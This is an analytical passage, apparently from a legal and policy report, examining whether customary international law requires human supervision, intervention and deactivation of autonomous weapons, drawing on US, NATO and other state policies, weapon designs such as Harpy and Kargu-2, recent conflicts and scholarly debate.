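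The text says that military use of AI "must" comply with applicable international law, but that states "should" adopt the listed measures, including the one on deactivation. The endorsing states also say that they "will" implement the measures, which is a political promise and more than a recommendation. Nothing in the text presents deactivation as a legal duty.

The promise also covers only responses to "unintended behavior", and deactivation is just one example of such a response. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the borrowed bus after the bus has gone back to carrying civilians, because it still matches the target profile. The weapon is behaving as its designers intended, so it is debatable whether the promise applies at all. The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies even when the weapon is working as intended.

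Supervision has an even smaller place in the Declaration. Endorsing states should have senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of weapons and other high-consequence AI. This is oversight of programmes and decisions, which an official in the capital could provide without anyone watching a particular munition. The Declaration also recommends training users to understand the systems and resist automation bias, which would help anyone assigned to supervise a weapon.

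It is less certain how much the Declaration still reflects American views. The United States opposed the 2025 UN resolutions on military AI, then declined to endorse a non-binding declaration at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither decision cancelled the Political Declaration, which has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, but they suggest that it is better evidence of what the United States considered prudent in 2023 than of what it would accept as law today.

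The A Coruña meeting was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action" in 2023, including China and the United States. More than 60 endorsed the Seoul "Blueprint for Action" in 2024, including the United States but not China. By late February 2026, 40 of the 85 states that attended the third summit had endorsed its "Pathways to Action", according to RSIS, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

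Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) describes the text proposed in A Coruña as a 20-point declaration covering human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and training. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to attendees, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. States that refused to sign therefore did not necessarily reject oversight, and those that signed may have done so as much out of loyalty to the hosts as out of conviction about weapons.

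China made its own political commitment in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping launched a Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Initiative. Under it, as China told the Secretary-General, countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". Taken literally, that would be stricter than anything in the American-led Declaration, since an autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link is hardly under anyone's control. However, China did not explain what the phrase means for a weapon in flight, and it offered the initiative as a guide to responsible conduct, not a statement of what custom requires.

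### Refusals and exceptions

Some governments resist a general standard of human control. The summary in A/79/88 records the view that a focus on meaningful human control "was not useful" and that a single standard would be inappropriate. It also records the view that human control is "not an end in itself", though it might help states carry out their obligations under IHL. A government with these views rejects a uniform duty of control but could still accept that a particular attack needs a supervisor.

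The summary does not say which governments made these remarks, so it is not enough on its own to show that any of them is a persistent objector. A state seeking that status would have to object in its own name, as Türkiye did in Geneva when it denied that the expert group's text required constant direct human control.

Finland wants humans to keep the decision to use force and supports international regulation, but it says in a footnote to its submission that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", provided the state has otherwise ensured compliance with IHL. Finland would instead require each weapon to have a specific and limited mission, and a person to approve any substantial change to that mission. On this view, a munition could lawfully fly out of radio range as long as it could not change its own mission. This position is hard to reconcile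 with a rule requiring constant supervision, but it is consistent with a duty to supervise where feasible.

Germany made an exception for missile defence. It wrote that systems such as Patriot "can and must" be able to engage targets on their own once a crew has activated them, and saw no legal or ethical problem with this. It reasoned that Patriot is automatic, not autonomous, because its algorithms are deterministic, meaning they follow fixed rules instead of calculating probabilities. Several states made the same argument for other anti-aircraft and missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades.

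Germany's distinction may be reasonable for deciding what a treaty should ban, but it does little to show whether a system is safe to leave unsupervised. In 2003, Patriot's fixed rules classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The distinction would also make a custom of supervision harder to prove, because crews have supervised missile defences for longer than any other autonomous weapons. If Germany is right to exclude missile defences, that experience does not count as practice with autonomous weapons.

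## What states do in their military rules, weapons and wars

Crews have supervised missile defences for longer than any other autonomous weapons, and US military rules make that arrangement the easiest to approve. The Department of Defense first issued the rules in 2012 as Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is probably the most detailed text any armed force has published on the subject. No US statute governed these weapons when the Congressional Research Service published *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2016, so the directive had become national policy by default. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update, due by 3 September, so the 2023 provisions may have changed.

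### Supervision in the American directive

The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the Geneva talks do. It calls some of them "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements ... before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails.

That definition covers what the weapon allows a person to do. A ship's gun with a working override is operator-supervised even if the sailor beside it is asleep, although other provisions require the navy to train the sailor and the sailor to take appropriate care. The word "unacceptable" also allows some damage. A munition that destroyed one truck by mistake before its operator could stop it might still count as operator-supervised, depending on how much damage the Pentagon would accept.

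Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the armed forces field it. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from both reviews if it attacks only objects and defends a base or a crewed vessel or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks. Supervised weapons that attack only objects to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles are also exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in other ways, such as against people.

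A munition that seeks out radars and cannot be recalled would have to go through both reviews, but the directive does not ban it. The 2012 version likewise neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates.

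Just Security also says that, on a natural reading, the directive does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This goes further than the text, which lets officials approve such weapons and does not list the ones they have approved.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon must still be designed for human judgement, but officials no longer have to check that it is. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and to make the reviews transparent.

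### When a weapon cannot stay within its limits

The directive comes closest to requiring deactivation where it sets limits on engagements. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

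For example, the munition allowed to search one valley for 30 minutes might start to pursue a truck-mounted radar in the 28th minute, and the truck might then drive out of the valley. The munition would have to break off or request input from the officer. It could not continue without that input, and if it had no radio, it could only break off. Software that checks a clock and a map could therefore satisfy this provision without anyone watching.

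The provision gives less protection to refugees who approach a radar inside the valley in the tenth minute. The munition is still within its time and area limits, so nothing requires it to stop unless its users also set a limit on people near the target and its sensors can detect those people. The customary duty to cancel or suspend an attack would apply to its users if they learned of the refugees and could still act.

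Two other provisions concern deactivation directly. The controls must give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate the system's functions. Designers must build AI capabilities so that people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon adopted that wording in 2020, and the later Political Declaration closely follows it. Neither provision specifies how quickly the weapon must stop.

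The directive lists jamming as a possible cause of failure, so designers have to take it into account, but they do not have to eliminate the risk. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under that standard, an army could accept some loss of control over a weapon if the weapon was important enough and the expected number of mistakes was low.

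### The reasons the Pentagon gives

All these requirements appear under the heading "Policy". A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises or operates the weapons to follow the law of war, and lawyers must review each weapon for compliance with it. The stated purpose of the provisions on overriding and deactivating weapons is to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Those provisions do not cite the law of war as their source.

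The directive's aim of avoiding unintended engagements partly overlaps with the law of war, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what that law allows. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that overrides are how the United States carries out its duty to take feasible precautions, but that argument does not appear in the directive. A policy that helps soldiers obey the law is not enough to show that the United States accepts the policy itself as a legal requirement.

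The directive also excludes mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. The CIA's exclusion is weak evidence about the law either way, since the Pentagon cannot give the agency orders, but it means the directive describes the practice of only one department of the US government.

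Other governments can read the directive but know little about how the Pentagon applies it. In 2019, according to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet required the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) asked more than once whether that had changed, but the Pentagon did not say. Officials are more open about older defensive weapons. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said that the department had been integrating autonomy for decades, "from Aegis destroyers to ship- and ground-based Phalanx defense systems".

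The best-known American practice concerns human-supervised guns and missiles that protect people from incoming objects. Anything the Pentagon has approved or rejected in secret does not count as state practice.

### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, then rejected contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls the Pentagon's coercive measures against the company in February and March unprecedented.

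The phrase "any lawful use" leaves open whether the law requires human supervision. If customary law already required it, using Claude in a weapon that nobody could supervise would be unlawful, and the Pentagon's own condition would exclude it. Otherwise, only the company's safeguard and whatever the Pentagon chose to keep in its directive would restrict that use.

In the debate that followed, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that a human is "always in the loop", citing US laws and department policies. It is unclear which laws the official meant, since senators were only that summer proposing to write a supervision requirement into statute, and the directive itself permits weapons with no one in the loop. The remark may well be accurate about current practice, but the official was not claiming that international law obliges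 every state to do the same.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the military and the intelligence agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to observe how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed".

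Although monitoring and corrective action closely resemble supervision and intervention, the definition covers every AI system in national security, including software that sorts documents, and correcting a system could mean repairing it the following week. The requirement is also one of four "pillars" of the administration's policy. The memorandum separately requires AI systems to comply with applicable laws, which suggests that controllability was not meant as another term for legal compliance.

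Another clause seems to respond to the dispute with Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This is compatible with the White House's aim that the government be able to correct these systems, because the ICRC's demand concerns the people using a weapon and does not entitle its manufacturer to block an attack.

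The memorandum also ordered officials to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year after that. Annual review can be good policy in a fast-moving field, but a rule that officials reconsider every year is weaker evidence that the government feels bound by a lasting legal duty, unless the Pentagon cites such a duty when it keeps the rule.

### Proposals in Congress

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow for supervision by human operators and include methods for intervention or termination. The bill would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how the weapons selected targets. According to Liang, the draft is meant to clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which had never been clearly defined.

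This is close to the ICRC's list, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, although it largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators. The same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently treats buying more autonomous weapons as compatible with requiring that people be able to stop them.

The looser version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June would tell the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave the details to the department. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

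A statute would count as American practice and would be harder to undo than a directive, but a committee's draft carries much less weight. It is also unclear whether the draft reflects acceptance of supervision as an international legal duty, because the senators listed supervision separately from compliance with international law. They could have been writing an existing international duty into domestic law or creating a domestic one because they thought it wise.

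The US armed forces are reorganising to use more of these systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command publishes its orders to operators, they may eventually reveal more about American practice than the directive does.

### Published rules in other countries

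America's allies use similar language. NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in October 2021, include "governability", which calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 wording, so it shows that the allies were willing to adopt the American policy, but it is not evidence that each of them reached the same view independently. NATO lists lawfulness as a separate principle, so it again treats deactivation as responsible practice rather than a legal requirement.

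Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. An officer could therefore comply by restricting a munition to one valley for 30 minutes before launching it, then leaving it unsupervised. Britain holds that existing IHL is enough to regulate these weapons, and evidently does not think it always requires real-time supervision.

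India introduced a framework for trustworthy military AI in October 2024. It is also policy, built on general principles such as reliability, safety and transparency. These principles may lead engineers to add an abort function, but they are standards for evaluating all kinds of AI and do not specify when a weapon's operator should intervene.

China, Russia, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine have published much less about what their operators must do, so most of the evidence comes from their diplomats. China has promised human control only as a political commitment. Russia and Türkiye refer to existing law, but Russia wants each state to choose the form of control, and Türkiye accepts limits authorised in advance. In Geneva, Israel addressed foreseeing a weapon's effects, not stopping the weapon. Ukraine has good reason to keep its operating procedures secret from Russia.

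Unlike most of the American and NATO language, Russia's and Türkiye's explanations are legal, but both governments invoke the law to preserve their freedom to use autonomous weapons without a human supervisor. The texts that refer most clearly to deactivation present it as policy rather than as a legal requirement.

### Which weapons a person can stop

Weapons designers have made very different choices about abort functions. The examples below describe publicly known features and reported uses, which may differ from what a particular army has installed or switched on.

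| Weapon | What selects the target | How a person can stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship's gun in automatic mode | Software | The crew overrides the gun |
| Harpy | Software that detects radar signals | The operator has no role after launch |
| Harop | An operator using its camera | The operator aborts over the radio link |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | An operator | The operator waves it off while the link works |
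| Altius 600 and 700, as reportedly used | Software proposes and an operator decides | The operator withholds consent or aborts |
| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | Software | No known means if it flies without a link |

Harpy and Harop make the clearest comparison because Israel Aerospace Industries makes both. Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and the company markets it as a fire-and-forget weapon. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The later Harop carries a camera, and the company promotes the operator's ability to abort its attack. Israel therefore had the technology to put a person in control of a loitering munition, but its industry continued to offer Harpy, which lacks that control.

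Harpy weakens the argument that custom requires every autonomous weapon to have an off switch. Israel has sold it to several countries, including China and India, and it has been in service for about three decades. Its defenders can point out that it attacks only radars, which are usually military, and that its fuel limits how long it can search. Those features may make a particular attack lawful, but they are set before launch and don't allow anyone to deactivate the weapon afterwards.

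When an operator picks the Harop's target, it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's test. The same is true of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a target after losing the radio link, but a person flew the munition and handed over control only for the final dive. AeroVironment, its maker, advertises a "wave-off" function for calling off an attack. The abort functions that manufacturers advertise most prominently are therefore often on weapons whose targets are already chosen by a person. They show that an abort function is feasible in a small munition, which matters to the duty of precaution, but they are poor evidence of a practice specific to autonomous weapons.

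These functions also depend on the link. If a Switchblade loses contact during its final dive, a person has chosen the target but nobody can call off the attack. The weapon would meet a requirement that a human select the target, but not a requirement that a human be able to deactivate it, at least for the last few seconds.

It can be hard to tell from a weapon's hardware how much control its operator has. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. The drones could therefore run as autonomous weapons, but their software settings and the orders their users follow reportedly keep them semi-autonomous.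 An army could change both without any change that an outsider could see.

None of these designs comes with a legal explanation. An army has sufficient reason to pay for an abort function whatever the law requires, because the function lets it save an expensive munition when the target turns out to be a decoy and protects its own troops.

### What happened in combat

The most famous case comes from Libya's civil war. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones did not need a data connection to their operators to attack, and some analysts concluded that they had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the entire precision strike.

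Both accounts could be true, since soldiers do not always use a weapon as its maker intends. The public evidence shows that people believed the drone could attack without a link to an operator, but not that a particular Kargu-2 chose a target by itself or killed anyone in doing so. STM also advertises the ability to abort a mission, but that command cannot reach a drone that is out of contact.

The strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in Ukraine is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, its sensors and software let it find, select and attack targets even where jamming cuts off all radio control. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but it also has access to the wreckage, which can reveal a camera, a processor and perhaps the software. Establishing whether an operator had picked the target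 before a given strike is much harder, so the V2U's capability is better documented than its autonomous use.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is easier to classify. Small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia, and they could continue their approach and identify aircraft by camera after losing the signal. Just Security reports that operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens. On the Chair's understanding of the 2026 characterisation, people had therefore determined the targets. Spiderweb looks like human selection followed by an unsupervised final approach, although any drone that could choose among the aircraft in a group partly determined which one was hit.

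The best-known uses of AI in Gaza come before anyone orders a strike. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. On either account, the software suggested or organised targets and people ordered the attacks. A 20-second check, if it happened, would be a serious failure of judgement, similar to the rubber-stamping of a machine's choices that Boulanin and colleagues warn about. But a soldier with an abort button would not have corrected it, because the aircraft would have been striking the person the officer had approved.

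In Sudan, the army and the rival Rapid Support Forces have both used armed drones heavily, sometimes over long distances. A drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch attacks a place that a person chose. Claims that drones in Sudan have selected their own targets remain unconfirmed. The Rapid Support Forces are also not a state, so their conduct cannot contribute to state practice.

AI was used at several stages of the strike process in the 2026 war with Iran. Just Security describes AI as automating or advising on steps before and after someone aims and fires a weapon. This does not confirm that any weapon selected its own targets. Autonomous fire was most likely in missile defence, where crews have little time to act, but outsiders rarely learn which mode a crew was using.

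Under the ICRC's broad definition, the naval mines in the Strait of Hormuz are the clearest example of unsupervised autonomous weapons in that war. But the United States excludes mines from its directive on autonomous weapons, and mines have separate rules, so their use is weak evidence of how states believe they must handle loitering munitions.

In these wars, the best-documented attacks are those in which a person chose the target. Nobody outside the unit involved can confirm the attacks that would most directly test a rule on supervision.

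### Complaints between governments

If states believed that supervision was compulsory, we would expect some to accuse their enemies of neglecting it. The public complaints about these incidents were mostly about other things. The UN panel, whose experts did not speak for a government, treated the supply of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a breach of the arms embargo. Russia's defence ministry called Spiderweb a terrorist attack. Ukrainian intelligence publicised the V2U as a new enemy weapon and described how it worked. The Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions records STM's denial but no protest from one government to another about a missing supervisor or off switch.

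A protest could have gone through private diplomatic channels, or received little attention. Governments also have practical reasons for staying silent. The victim of a strike can seldom tell whether anyone was supervising the weapon, so it is simpler to accuse the attacker of hitting civilians, which is unlawful whether a person or a machine selected the target. A state developing similar weapons may also not want to commit itself to a standard it would have to meet later.

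The closest thing to an accusation is in the memorandum NSPM-11, where the White House alleges that America's competitors have used AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". This shows that the United States considers a lack of oversight worth criticising. But the memorandum does not name a country, describe an incident or identify a legal duty that anyone broke, and the allegation appears in a passage explaining why American forces should adopt AI faster.

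## The case for and against an existing customary rule

Governments have rarely, if ever, complained publicly that an enemy left an autonomous weapon unsupervised. The case for an existing customary rule therefore rests mainly on what states have said and on how they design and operate their weapons. The claim that custom already requires human control could refer to any of four duties, and evidence for one may not support the others. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, which takes no orders after launch, shows how much these duties differ.

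| Candidate rule | What a state must do | Does Harpy comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Keep the use of force under some form of human control | Yes, if limits set before launch count |
| Supervision | Have a person watch the weapon while it operates, able to step in | No |
| Timely deactivation | Be able to end the weapon's ability to attack before it does unlawful harm | Only if running out of fuel counts and happens soon enough |
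| Built-in deactivation | Design or buy only weapons that allow timely deactivation | The same, but the state could break the rule before any attack |

### The argument that custom already requires control

The claim that such a rule already exists is at least ten years old. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, reported that so few states had opposed the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" that some people thought it already bound every state, either as new custom or as an old rule that had only recently come to light. Peter Asaro, one of the scholars Crootof cites, wrote more cautiously of an "emerging norm", which is not yet law.

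Supporters of a customary rule now have much more evidence. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting in April 2018 stressed the need for human control, according to Human Rights Watch. The expert group adopted texts by consensus in 2019, 2023 and 2026 that all give people some role, and American, British and NATO policies do too. Even Russia calls human control important. No major military power openly defends weapons that operate without any human control.

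Germany went further in 2014, telling the CCW's experts that the principle of human control was "already implicitly inherent" in IHL (quoted in Akkuş 2023, *An Assessment of the Acceptance of Meaningful Human Control as a Norm*). This is better evidence of acceptance as law than a policy promise or a call for a treaty, because Germany was describing existing law.

No treaty states this principle, which may seem odd if it is so basic. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, explained that international law had always rested on the assumption that humans would decide whether to use force, and that nobody had needed to make this explicit. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, quotes Heyns and suggests that human control is found in the spirit of IHL "rather than in the letter".

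This probably best explains the lack of older statements, but an assumption about how the world works is not necessarily a rule. Drafters of maritime law long assumed that ships had crews, because no ship could sail without one, but that assumption alone did not make uncrewed ships illegal.

Hughes's doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020), reaches a similar result without relying on a new custom. Hughes describes four layers of control over an autonomous weapon. Politicians decide whether to fight with it, procurement officials review it, developers decide how it recognises targets, and soldiers decide how to use it in an attack. Several rules of IHL require judgements that Hughes thinks machines can never make, so the law already requires people in these layers to take the key decisions. But they can take those decisions before launch and leave the attack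 itself to the machine, so the thesis supports human control but not a duty to supervise.

### The argument that it does not

Bode, a political scientist who wants stronger human control, finds no provision in IHL that requires weapons to remain under human control. Akkuş concludes that "meaningful human control" adds nothing to existing standards and that writing it into law could blur rules that are now clear. However, the article's introduction calls for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which is inconsistent with this conclusion. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* suggests there may be value in recognising a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement, which implies that custom does not already contain one.

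Other scholars object specifically to a supervision requirement. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits on a weapon's operations and targets can preserve control and clear responsibility even if nobody supervises the weapon after launch. If he is right, a state can sincerely support human control and still reject a duty to supervise.

Crootof is mainly concerned that a strict rule would outlaw too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Crootof replies that many weapons already in use would fail this test, and quotes the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observed that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. A commander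 might also have to give up a precise munition in favour of a piloted bomber that puts more people at risk. Crootof would therefore reject any definition of control that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians.

Supporters of a customary rule can answer most of this objection by limiting the rule to weapons that select their own targets. That would exclude rocks and fire-and-forget missiles but still cover Harpy. To accommodate Harpy, supporters would have to accept a fuel limit as a form of deactivation or require an abort function only where feasible. The second option would bring the rule very close to the existing duty of precaution.

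### Can states ask for a treaty on what is already law?

States sometimes use a treaty to write down a rule that already binds them. In 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law, and two years later states adopted a convention that confirmed it. A call for a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore does not rule out an existing customary rule.

The reasons governments give are a bigger problem for the claim that a customary rule already exists. JURIST reports that at the November Review Conference, most participating governments maintained that states had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Russia replied that IHL already governed the technology. The governments most likely to want human supervision tend to say that the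 law is incomplete, while those that call it complete tend not to think it requires supervision.

The campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines is a partial precedent. Crootof recalls that campaigners argued the mines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that mines that destroy or deactivate themselves were not inherently indiscriminate. The campaigners were entitled to make this legal argument while also seeking a treaty. The ban eventually came from the 1997 treaty, which binds only the states that joined it.

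### How much one state's denial weighs

After Türkiye declined to acknowledge the 2026 text as settled custom, the Chair asked whether anyone else wanted to speak on the issue, and nobody did, according to the United Nations transcript. The other delegations' silence does not show that they agreed with Türkiye, because those that hoped to adopt the report that night had good reason not to start an argument about customary law.

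Türkiye's statement mainly prevents anyone from citing the consensus as evidence of Türkiye's own legal belief, and does not change what other states believe. The statement is also narrow, because Türkiye rejected constant direct control but did not address deactivation.

The denial matters more because other governments have said similar things. Finland, which supports international regulation, also rejects a constant requirement. Akkuş recounts that the British Ministry of Defence accepted in 2011 that an attack could be lawful even if no person had authorised it or assessed the target. These governments have different interests and spoke in different forums, so they are hard to dismiss as a single objector and its supporters.

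### One phrase with several meanings

*What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, published by the European Society of International Law, describes a general consensus on keeping human control but no agreement on what it is. Crootof illustrates the problem with three imaginary states. State X thinks a person must approve each action, State Y wants an operator who can watch and veto, and State Z considers the original programming sufficient. An American delegate reportedly implied a view similar to State Z's in 2014, that people control autonomous weapons because they program them.

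Crootof sees some advantage in the vagueness. For example, governments could agree that everyone has a right to life and argue later about abortion and capital punishment. The bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering are legally binding even though they are also imprecise.

This argument is a good reply to the objection that a vague rule cannot be custom. But it does not let supporters fill in the details as they like, because a general custom can include only what states broadly agree on. States X, Y and Z might all condemn a weapon that chose its own war aims, while only X and Y insist that someone be able to stop an attack. The agreement among all three would support a ban on such a weapon, which hardly anyone wants to build, but not a duty to supervise. If each state can also decide for itself what form control takes, as Russia proposes, the rule would be difficult to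 break at all.

Commentators sometimes overlook this gap. Winter's article for JURIST treats the Chair's 2026 wording on human judgement and control as conforming to the appeal by the Secretary-General and the ICRC president for supervision, intervention and deactivation. The two are compatible, but a state could accept the Chair's wording and reject all three demands.

### What air defence has made normal

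Air defence crews provide the longest record of people supervising autonomous weapons. Bode thinks that record should worry anyone who wants meaningful control. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and examined four systems, including Patriot, that were involved in shooting down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that automation had made the operators' role smaller but harder, since operators might have only seconds to judge the output of a very complex machine.

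According to *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), France's Crotale, for example, automates target detection and tracking to save time, and the operator has only a limited period to override the software's choice of sensor.

At least 89 states operate air defences with automated or autonomous features. Bode argues that decades of using them have led states to treat a reduced human role as normal, and therefore appropriate. No government had to announce this standard or even intend it. Bode adds that when CCW delegations mention these systems at all, some cite them as a gold standard of human control.

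Loitering munitions may be following the same pattern. Bode counts at least 15 militaries that have them. The anti-personnel models in one catalogue can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away, so the user may not know at launch exactly what they will hit. Most manufacturers say a person stays in or on the loop, but many of these munitions appear able to attack without one. Before the UN report on Libya, for instance, the maker of the Kargu-2 advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode extends the argument to software that recommends targets, partly because of automation bias.

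Bode does not claim that these practices are customary law. They are not uniform enough, governments do not consistently say that the law permits or requires them, and much of what armies do is hidden. Bode therefore distinguishes the legal order, which includes treaties and custom, from a wider "normative order" made up of whatever states treat as acceptable. Practice might gradually change how governments interpret the main rules of IHL, or the rules might stay the same on paper while armies act on a lower standard.

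State practice also determines what a customary rule requires. If a duty to supervise rests mainly on practice in missile defence, a state could fulfil it by giving one operator a screen and a few seconds to decide. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was supervising its weapon in that sense.

The accidents are weaker evidence of what states accept. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone badly wrong, and an army that has just shot down an allied jet is unlikely to think its crew had enough control. Armed forces changed some tactics as a result, but Bode and Watts found no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep automating these systems. This suggests that governments saw the accidents as problems to manage rather than as proof that the human role had become too small.

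### How the four rules fare

A duty to keep some human control over force has the strongest claim to be existing law. States accept the principle very widely, and people decide to activate even the most autonomous weapons in use. Some of the support carries less legal weight than it seems to. In 2015, for example, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control, but the Commission is made up of independent experts, not governments. The duty probably exists in a limited form, either as custom or because the rules on attacks already bind people. It would forbid a state from handing the whole decision to use force to a machine and disclaiming responsibility.

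A general duty to supervise is much harder to establish, and custom does not seem to require supervision of every autonomous weapon. In 2021 the ICRC said that operators supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time. The ICRC (2026) now says that armed forces "often" use such weapons under human supervision. The new wording may not reflect a measured decline, but "often" falls well short of the virtually uniform practice that the International Court of Justice required in the North Sea case. Egypt comes close to claiming that supervision is a legal duty, while Finland and Türkiye reject requiring it at all times.

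The evidence for a customary rule on timely deactivation depends on what counts as deactivation. If a person must be able to stop the weapon, it consists mainly of policies such as the Pentagon's and NATO's, along with abort functions that armies have practical reasons to want. Costa Rica's statement that control requires an off switch is one of the few that connect deactivation to existing law. If it is enough for the weapon to stop by itself, practice is far more uniform, because a flying munition eventually runs out of fuel or power. But that physical limit is not evidence of what states believe the law requires. The law on mines supports a narrower duty not to leave a lost weapon dangerous indefinitely.

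A duty to build in deactivation has the weakest support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes even the American requirement to design weapons for human judgement as policy rather than law. Even a customary duty to review new weapons is disputed. Schmitt and Thurnher think it exists, but a chapter in *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021) finds too little practice and acceptance as law to establish a duty to review weapons before fielding them. If custom does not require states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, it is unlikely to require them to fit an abort function.

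### Which states count most, and which could be exempt

The International Law Commission would give particular attention to states heavily involved in making, using or facing these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel and Ukraine clearly qualify, as does Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2. China qualifies as a buyer of Harpy and a major military power with an interest in the technology, although Bellinger and Haynes's emphasis on a history of fighting might give it less weight. Armenia also qualifies because its forces faced loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh, but Costa Rica, which has no army, does not.

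Ukraine may be the most instructive case because it both uses these weapons and is attacked with them. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage of an attack. A person may have chosen the target earlier, so these may not all be autonomous weapons. Still, Ukraine has not treated continuous human approval as essential.

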